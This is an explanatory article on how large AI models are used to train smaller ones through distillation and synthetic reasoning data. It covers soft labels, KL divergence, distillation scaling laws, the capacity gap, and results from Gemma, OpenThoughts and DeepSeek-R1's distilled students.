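# Using powerful AI models to train smaller ones: distillation, synthetic data and the partial automation of AI development

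## How a language model is trained, and where another model can help

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training one takes enormous amounts of text and, at several stages, a good deal of human work. People clean the text, write example answers, compare replies and set problems. Developers now give part of this work to existing models. The model that helps is called the teacher, and the model trained on its output is called the student. Distillation means training a student to reproduce its teacher's behaviour. Synthetic data is text that a model has written or rewritten for training, used in place of text collected from people.

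### Tokens, logits and the loss

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. One common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rarer words are split into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which splits into "high" and "est".

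At each position in a text the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. Softmax converts these into probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 per cent. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax changes how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability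 of "all" rises to 59 per cent, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. The probabilities hold more information than the drawn word, since a reader who sees only "all" cannot tell that "the" had a probability of 33 per cent.

The standard measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In this example, the loss would be −ln 0.44, or about 0.8, if the text continued with "all", and about 2.5 if it continued with "that". Training averages the loss over many tokens, calculates how each of the network's weights contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. During training, the model always receives the true preceding text, even where it would have predicted something else. In use, it has to build on its own output, including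 its mistakes, and this mismatch causes problems for student models that train purely by imitation.

### From raw text to a useful assistant

Pre-training applies this procedure to very large amounts of text, often trillions of tokens. Nobody has to annotate the text, because the next token is already there to check each prediction against. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but only continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and facts about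 the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Post-training, the later training that shapes useful behaviour, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The loss is the same as before, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning often comes next. People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those marks. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that replies the reward model scores highly become more likely. These steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert points out that fine-tuning pushes the model token by token towards one particular text, whereas RLHF works on whole replies and also provides examples of what to avoid.

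For tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics or programming, developers can do without the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier does the scoring: a check that does not depend on any model's opinion, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the objective compactly:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

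The dataset $D$ contains questions $q$ with reference answers $a$. The model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, produces an output $o$, and the verifier compares $o$ with $a$ and returns a reward $r$. Training raises the average reward. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several complete attempts, called rollouts, from the model for the same question and scores each against the rest of its group. If two attempts in eight succeed, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight fail, they all score the same and provide no training signal.

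The reward is also sparse. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a model that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic question. Training on the reward makes the whole attempt less likely, but doesn't show the model whether its mistake was in the order of operations or the arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning gives feedback on every token, but the text isn't the model's own. On-policy distillation combines the two advantages by having a teacher model score each token of the student's own rollouts.

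### Measuring how far apart two models are

When one model trains on another's probabilities, the developer needs a number for the distance between them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree exactly and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is called the forward KL when the teacher comes first and the reverse KL when the student does. The table gives both values, computed with natural logarithms, for two mismatched pairs of distributions over two possible next tokens, A and B.

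| Teacher (A, B) | Student (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the top row, the teacher picks B half the time and the student almost never does. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it is large here, and it grows without limit as the student's probability for B approaches zero. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices. The student nearly always picks A, which the teacher also often picks, so reverse KL stays modest and can never exceed 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. In the bottom row, the student picks B half the time although the teacher almost never does, and reverse KL is the larger of the two. Forward KL thus penalises a student for leaving out what the teacher does, while reverse KL penalises it for doing what the teacher would not.

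The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student is too small to match its teacher perfectly, as is usually the case. With a perfect match, the divergence would be zero in both directions. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe what happens to such a student when the teacher has two distinct good answers. Forward KL makes the student cover both and assign some probability to bad text in between, whereas reverse KL makes it concentrate on one and neglect the other. They consider reverse KL preferable for generating language because one coherent answer is better than a mixture of two, although the student's output is less varied.

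Both directions of KL divergence appear in ordinary training. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning minimize forward KL, because average cross-entropy on a fixed body of text equals the forward KL from that text to the model plus a constant. RLHF commonly adds a penalty to the reward, proportional to the reverse KL between the model and a saved earlier copy. This penalty keeps the model from drifting far from that copy as training increases its reward.

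### What people did, and what a model can supply

Each stage has required its own kind of human labour. For pre-training, engineers write and tune the filters that strip out menus and boilerplate, remove duplicates and screen for abuse. This takes judgement, and van Duijn and colleagues note that automatic filters can discard legitimate text in dialects such as African American English. For fine-tuning, people write the demonstrations. One early collection, Natural Instructions, covered 61 tasks, with human-written instructions and 193,000 worked instances. Preference tuning needs people to rank replies, and RLVR needs problems with reliable answers. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as highly labour-intensive and say that synthetic data is making it less so.

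| Stage | Work that people did | What a model can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Collecting, cleaning and selecting text | Quality labels; rewritten or new text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Writing demonstrations | Responses; probabilities for each token |
| Preference tuning | Ranking replies | Rankings; scores |
| RLVR | Setting problems and writing checks | New problems and tests; grades for each token |

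Each entry in the last column involves data, labels or training signals. Data is the training material, such as a document, a problem or a worked solution. A label is a judgement about existing material, such as that one reply is better than another or that a web page is worth keeping. A training signal is a number used directly to compute the weight update, such as a reward for a rollout or the teacher's probability for a token. The boundaries are loose. A model's ranking of two replies is a label when developers store it, and the scores from a reward model trained on many such rankings are training signals.

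A developer's options depend partly on their access to the teacher model. Anyone who can query the teacher can collect its text, but matching its full probabilities requires its logits, which companies that sell access to their best models generally withhold. With text alone, distillation amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the text the teacher generates, as van Duijn and colleagues show.

### Three directions of help

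The most familiar arrangement uses a strong model to train a smaller one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights), and transferred its step-by-step reasoning to smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Developers do this mostly to save money, since small models cost far less to run.

A model can also teach itself, usually with the help of outside information. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, developers keep the reasoning that reached the right answer, and the model trains on it. The answer key provides new information, even though the model wrote the reasoning. Another method, On-Policy Self-Distillation, runs the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the correct answer and guides the student, which sees only the question. However,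 van Duijn and colleagues cite work in which repeated self-distillation brought measurable gains, up to a point, with no new data.

Finally, an older model can help to train a stronger successor. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this as a loop in which a model generates raw material, a curation step filters and scores it, and a new model trains on the result and can then generate material for the next round. They warn that closing the loop in this way puts the stability of training and the quality of the result at considerable risk. Imitation alone is not enough here, because the successor is meant to surpass the older model. This arrangement is the closest to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that build better ones in turn.

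### Spreading ability or adding to it

The significance of this practice depends on which uses of a teacher add to existing abilities and which only spread them. Bengio and colleagues argue that distillation cannot directly advance the most capable models because it needs an existing teacher, though it can speed the spread of what those models can do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes a similar limit for that method, because training reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes.

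Neither claim settles the matter, partly because "ability" can mean different things. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a hundred tries, and training raises this to nearly every try. That is an enormous improvement if the model gets only one attempt. But if it gets 500 attempts and needs to succeed only once, the training makes hardly any difference, because the model would have managed that more than 99 per cent of the time even before this training. It also matters which model an ability is new to, since R1's small students gained skills that R1 already had. The underlying question about training in general is whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from pre-training, with post-training only making it usable. That question remains open, and van Duijn and colleagues do not resolve it.

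## Copying the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to replace slow models with faster ones. Training many models on the same data and averaging their predictions reliably improves almost any machine-learning system, but running the whole ensemble for every user takes too much computation. In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained one small model to reproduce the outputs of a large ensemble by minimising the squared difference between the two sets of logits. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) generalised the method and named it distillation. Both papers dealt with classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels. A language model does the same at every position in a text, with the tokens of its vocabulary as the labels, so the method applies directly.

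### Soft labels and temperature

Suppose a teacher with a vocabulary of three words is given the opening "The cat sat on the", and its logits are 5 for "mat", 3 for "sofa" and 0 for "moon". The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Ordinary training text supplies only the word that came next. If that word is "mat", the target is 1 for "mat" and 0 for the other two, which is called a hard label. The teacher's full set of probabilities is called a soft label.

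The probabilities that a soft label gives to wrong answers show which mistakes are nearly right. Suppose two students both give "mat" a probability of 0.88, but one gives "sofa" 0.12 and "moon" 0.01, while the other reverses these two. With the hard label, the loss is 0.13 for both students, so training does not favour either. With the soft label, the cross-entropy is 0.40 for the first and 0.74 for the second. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier will very rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but that error is still many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot.

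When the teacher is confident, this information is hard to use because the probabilities of the wrong answers are so close to zero that they barely affect the loss. Raising the temperature $T$ above 1 increases these probabilities. At $T = 2$ the three words get 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, and the ratio of "mat" to "moon" falls from 148 to 12. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network classifies an image of a handwritten 2 and gives "3" a probability of one in a million and "7" one in a billion. At $T = 20$, the 3 has about half the probability of the 2, and the 7 about a third.

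The student trains at the same raised temperature and returns to $T = 1$ for use. Where the true answer is available, developers usually mix it in:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,(-\log q_y) \;+\; \lambda\, T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}}$$

Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $q_y$ is the student's ordinary probability for the true answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is the forward KL divergence. Raising the temperature shrinks the soft term's gradient by roughly $1/T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the balance roughly constant. At very high temperatures, minimising the soft term amounts to minimising the squared difference between the logits (once each set is shifted to average zero), so the 2006 method is a special case.

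Hinton and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one made 146 when trained normally but 74 when trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. They chose the size of that correction using the test set, which inflates the figure somewhat, but the smaller network could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

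Their speech-recognition experiment shows how much data soft labels can replace. A network trained on about 2,000 hours of speech classified 58.9 per cent of short sound frames correctly. When trained on only 3 per cent of that data, a network reached 44.5 per cent with hard labels and 57.0 per cent with soft labels. The teacher had trained on the full set, so the student learned from the missing data indirectly. The soft labels transferred existing ability very efficiently.

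### What the method needs

Many closed models do not expose their logits (*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, 2026), so the teacher is usually the developer's own model or one with downloadable weights.

The two models also need a shared vocabulary. If they split text differently, entry 5,000 in the teacher's list and entry 5,000 in the student's stand for different fragments, and comparing their probabilities is meaningless. Even models from the same family can need some adjustment. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) describes distilling the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, into the 1-billion version. The student has 262,144 outputs. The teacher has 64 more, one of them a marker for images and the rest unused. These extra outputs were dropped, and the remaining probabilities were rescaled to add up to one.

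Finally, the teacher has to process every token that the student trains on. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the computation needed for each training token, and a teacher seven times the student's size more than triples it.

Developers can run the teacher once and store its outputs for several students, but the full outputs take up too much space to store easily. With 262,144 entries at two bytes each, one token takes up about half a megabyte, and two trillion tokens would take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Developers usually keep only the most probable entries and rescale them. In the three-word example, keeping two entries leaves "mat" and "sofa" almost unchanged and sets "moon" to zero. The student then learns to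 treat every discarded word as impossible. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google DeepMind drew 256 entries per token, about a thousandth of the vocabulary, at random, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and set the others to zero. Drawing at random means that less likely words are sometimes kept.

### Use in pre-training and mid-training

Google DeepMind adopted distillation for pre-training because small models were improving very little when trained on more text. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models on a larger model's probabilities, while the 27-billion-parameter model learned from text alone. In a controlled test, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without a teacher and 67.7 with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Distillation also helped models of 200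 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters by similar amounts. Google DeepMind used distillation to train every model in the next generation, including the largest, which had 27 billion parameters.

Results are more mixed in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which the model keeps predicting the next token, but on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation in pre-training and mid-training, using the same mixture of text, students with 1 billion parameters and teachers with up to 13 billion. When the student started from random weights, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. When the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, only reasoning improved. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, its score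 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 40.4 to 57.8 per cent, while its average on three tests of factual recall fell from 30.3 to 29.0.

He and colleagues trace this to the teacher's confidence. Teachers give the next token a high probability in a worked calculation but are much less confident in general text, where it may be a name or a date. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67 per cent of the facts about which the teacher was most confident and only 5 per cent of those about which it was least confident. Most of the facts still to be learned were therefore those for which the teacher's probabilities were most spread out, and on these distillation reinforced the correct token only about half as strongly as ordinary training did. They propose distilling only on the fifth of tokens where the teacher is most confident and training on the true next token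 everywhere else. This raised the average reasoning score from 26.1 to 44.7 per cent and kept recall at 29.3 per cent. After further post-training, the recall gap disappeared and most of the reasoning gain remained.

The student generally did worse with the 13-billion teacher than with the 7-billion one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, also found little benefit from a larger teacher when they used on-policy distillation in mid-training. Their student had 1.7 billion parameters and their teachers 4 and 14 billion. On a set of 500 competition problems, the larger teacher answered 69 per cent correctly and the smaller one only 21 per cent, but the student reached 29.9 per cent with the larger teacher and 30.5 per cent with the smaller. On a second benchmark, the student did one point better with the larger teacher.

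### Scaling laws and the teacher's own cost

The most systematic account of when distillation pays comes from researchers at Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. Scaling laws of this kind predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Theirs adds the teacher:

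$$L_{\text{student}} = L_{\text{teacher}} + \frac{1}{L_{\text{teacher}}^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_{\text{teacher}}}{d_1\,\tilde{L}}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the student, $D$ the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde{L}$ the loss it would reach if it trained on those tokens without a teacher. The other symbols are positive constants estimated from the experiments. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The factor in front of that bracket grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The formula omits the teacher's size and training data because they matter only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for longer can replace a large one with the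 same loss.

The formula fits the measured losses to within about 1 per cent. But with positive constants, it can never predict a student loss below the teacher's, even though Busbridge and colleagues observed some students that did better than their teachers.

Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on which computation you count. Busbridge and colleagues distinguish four cases. The table applies them to an invented example, using the rule of thumb above. In the example, a 1-billion-parameter student trains on 100 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that was trained on 140 billion tokens.

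| Costs counted | When this is appropriate | Operations (× 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | Teacher and its stored outputs already exist | 0.6 |
| Plus running the teacher | Teacher exists, outputs do not | 2.0 |
| Plus training the teacher | New teacher, outputs shared by many students | 6.5 |
| Plus both | New teacher for a single student | 7.9 |

In the last case, the same amount of compute would have let the student train without a teacher on 1.3 trillion tokens, thirteen times as many. Busbridge and colleagues find that ordinary training always gives the lower loss when the total compute includes the teacher's training. If the teacher already exists, or will also be used for many students or by the public, distillation gives the lower loss up to a certain amount of data or compute, which is higher for larger students. Past that point ordinary training catches up, because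 with enough text it finds the best solution the student's size allows, while a distilled student is also limited by its teacher.

The Gemma 2 test looks less one-sided in this light. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, but running the 7-billion-parameter teacher more than doubled the compute used per token. With the same compute, the model without a teacher could have trained on about a trillion tokens instead of 500 billion. Equal tokens is still the right comparison when good text is scarcer than computing power, as it often is in mid-training. The Apple results also rely on a narrow measure, the loss on one collection of English web text, and the gains in reasoning that He and colleagues measured would not necessarily show up there.

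### The capacity gap

A better teacher can produce a worse student. In the Apple experiments, improving the teacher helped at first, then stopped helping, and eventually raised the student's loss. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew throughout, so the student matched each stronger teacher less closely. Busbridge and colleagues argue that this capacity gap is a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on their size. Training the teacher for longer can also create the gap, even if its size stays the same.

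In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested both routes. They trained 24 teachers, using four model sizes and six amounts of text, and used each to help pre-train the same 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The table shows how much some of these teachers raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, compared with training without a teacher.

| Teacher's training text | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
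|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion tokens | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 100 billion tokens | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion tokens | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

The 8-billion-parameter teacher was most useful after training on 30 billion tokens and became less useful as it improved. After 300 billion tokens, the teacher of the student's own size was the best of the three. These effects are small. The student's accuracy without a teacher was about 40 per cent, so the difference between +4.3 and +2.8 is only about 0.6 percentage points, and Lu and Liu describe the benchmark results as noisy. Even the strongest teacher was better than having no teacher. On held-out text of the kind the models trained on, the student's gain followed the teacher's loss regardless of the teacher's size, as the Apple formula predicts. This did not hold on other kinds of text, which suggests that a teacher's loss alone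 is a poor guide to choosing one.

The size of the gap may also depend on how long the student trains. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* suggests that studies favouring small teachers often use settings in which a worse teacher's vaguer predictions keep the student from overfitting, which helps it more than a better teacher's accuracy would.

One remedy is to use an intermediate teacher, often called a teacher assistant. The large model trains a medium-sized one, which then trains the small student, so each step covers a smaller gap. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the problem from 2019 and 2020, and a 2025 study that used such assistants. It notes that strong teachers can also fail when the student trains on its own attempts, for reasons that are less well understood. The compute needed to train an assistant counts against this method in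 the Apple accounting, unless the assistant has other uses. Lu and Liu's results suggest two options that don't require training another model: using an earlier saved copy of the large teacher, or giving the teacher's probabilities less weight relative to the true next token. For their 8-billion-parameter teacher, the best weight on its probabilities rose to 1.0 as its training text grew to 100 billion tokens, then fell back to 0.8 at 300 billion.

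## Training on text and reasoning that the teacher wrote

In most post-training distillation, the developer has the teacher write answers to a set of prompts, then fine-tunes the student on them as if people had written them. This is the simplest form of off-policy distillation. It does not require the teacher's probabilities, so it works with any teacher whose text the developer can obtain. How much the student gains depends heavily on the kind of text.

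### From prompts to a fine-tuned student

The developer first gathers prompts, such as competition problems, questions from web forums or model-written questions. The teacher answers each one, often several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. Software then filters the answers by comparing mathematical results with known solutions, running programs against unit tests and discarding garbled text. The student trains on the remaining answers with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), for example, the student reads the question as context, but the loss covers only the teacher's reasoning and final answer, so the student learns to answer questions rather than write them.

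*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the company Bespoke Labs collected answers from DeepSeek-R1, kept those that passed strict answer checks or unit tests, and used the roughly 17,000 resulting examples to fine-tune models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Text can replace the teacher's probabilities because fine-tuning already minimises the forward KL divergence from the training text to the model. Each answer the teacher writes is a random draw from its distribution, so training on enough answers pulls the student towards the same target as training on the full probabilities. Thinking Machines likewise notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution.

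The drawback of training on the teacher's text is that it gives a noisier signal than the logits. In the earlier example, a teacher that completes "The cat sat on the" 1,000 times would write "mat" about 876 times, "sofa" 118 times and "moon" 6 times. Each completion gives the student only one word, so it takes many to estimate the proportions that the logits give directly. In long answers, the same opening almost never recurs, so the student sees only one sampled word at each position. Developers compensate by using many answers. Filtering also changes what the student learns, because it imitates the answers that passed rather than the teacher's typical answer.

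Text also has practical advantages. The student's own tokenizer can split it, so the two models don't need a shared vocabulary. A company that withholds its model's probabilities still has to give customers the text, so they can try to copy the model through its public interface. Such attempts have led to commercial disputes. Raschka, who writes the newsletter *Ahead of AI*, does not consider training on a teacher's text to be distillation in the traditional sense, but the term is still used for it.

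### Copying ChatGPT's style

The method became popular in 2023, when researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model and released the result as Alpaca. Similar models soon followed, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better than the original models on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. On Natural Questions, one of the factual benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20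 to 15 per cent, while ChatGPT scored 31 per cent.

The students had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13 per cent of the time. The most heavily trained student did so 81 per cent of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. Factual scores may have dropped partly because the benchmark counts only exact matches and the students had learned to answer conversationally. But that would not explain why the crowd workers missed so many errors.

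Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble those in Natural Questions, and its score on that benchmark rose from 20 to 27 per cent. They concluded that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly helps the model use it. They also warned that training a student to repeat facts it has not learned may teach it to guess. They thought open models needed better pre-training more than further imitation.

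### What long reasoning changed

Before answering, reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, in which they try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenThoughts* that models such as Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, from Alibaba's Qwen team, let users see these chains of thought, which made it possible to train small models on them.

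People seldom write such text. The supplement to the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, notes that human answers often leave out reflection and verification steps. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can also check the result, so the developer can drop traces that end in a wrong answer.

Students may still be learning a style, but one that helps them solve problems. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the tokens that moved most in a student's rankings after it trained on such traces were mostly stylistic words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". In a chain of thought, "wait" often introduces a check, though it would add nothing to a chat reply.

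This would also explain why very little data can be enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers to 920 problems from past American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME). The fine-tuned model outperformed the best models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. A model can hardly learn much mathematics from 920 examples, so Qwen2.5-32B had probably learned most of it before the fine-tuning. Gudibande and colleagues had recommended improving base models, and these had improved greatly since LLaMA, so the traces alone don't explain the result.

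### DeepSeek-R1's students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known demonstration. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning traces. To produce the traces, DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each prompt several times and kept only the correct answers. Where fixed rules could not judge an answer, another DeepSeek model, V3, compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek estimates that creating its fine-tuning data cost $10,000 in chip rental, out of $294,000 for all of R1's post-training.

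DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models on two or three passes through this data, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. AIME tests competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
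| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters but came within about seven points of it on AIME. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far below it on science questions, which depend more on broad knowledge. All these scores are modest by current standards. Epoch AI's benchmark page *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* lists the 32-billion-parameter student at 64 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where the best model now reaches 96.

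DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. That model reached 47.0 per cent on AIME, 55.0 on GPQA Diamond and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, well below the distilled student on all three. In earlier trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics improved, but only to 22.3 per cent.

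A likely reason is that a weak model seldom solves hard problems, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce, while the teacher's traces supply them. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of creating the teacher, so it shows only that distillation is the better way to improve a small model once a strong one exists. DeepSeek concludes that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

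### Which data teaches best

DeepSeek did not release its 800,000 examples, so other researchers tried to build public equivalents. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices in building such a dataset matter. In each experiment, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples in a slightly different way, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on it and tested the resulting model on eight benchmarks.

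The choice of questions made the largest difference. Among 27 sources of programming questions, training on the best gave an average score 17 points higher than training on the worst. Combining the best two sources worked better than combining 16. Selecting difficult questions also helped, whether by asking a model to rate their difficulty or by keeping those that a model answered at greatest length. Having the teacher answer the same question 16 times was an easy way to enlarge the dataset, and worked about as well as using more questions.

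Checking the answers, however, brought no significant gain. In mathematics, students trained on answers that a GPT model had verified averaged 40.0, while those trained on the same number of randomly drawn answers averaged 41.6. This may be because a trace with a wrong result still contains many sound steps, and because filtering mostly removes answers to the hardest questions, which are the most useful. If so, the length and content of the reasoning matter more than whether every answer has passed a check.

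The best teacher was QwQ-32B, even though R1 outperformed it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on another science benchmark. Students that learned from QwQ scored higher than those that learned from R1, by 1.9 points with programming data and 2.6 with mathematics data. Guha and colleagues therefore used QwQ to write their final dataset, OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 69.0 per cent on AIME 2024, and across 12 benchmarks it averaged 12.4 points more than DeepSeek's student of the same size.

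Thinking Machines used this dataset to measure how progress depends on the amount of text. After training on 400,000 prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model reached 60 per cent on AIME 2024. Beyond the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, its score rose log-linearly, which means that each doubling of the data added about the same number of points:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70 per cent would take about 2 million prompts. Five times the data would thus add ten points, or a little over four per doubling, so reaching 80 per cent would take 10 million prompts. The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of prompts, and the company estimates that the teacher uses more than twice as much to write the text as the student uses to train on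 it.

The 2 million figure is extrapolated beyond the size of the dataset, and the trend cannot continue past 100 per cent. The same line does roughly match the other available result. It gives about 67 per cent at 1.2 million examples, where Guha and colleagues measured 69.0 per cent, although their student started from a different model.

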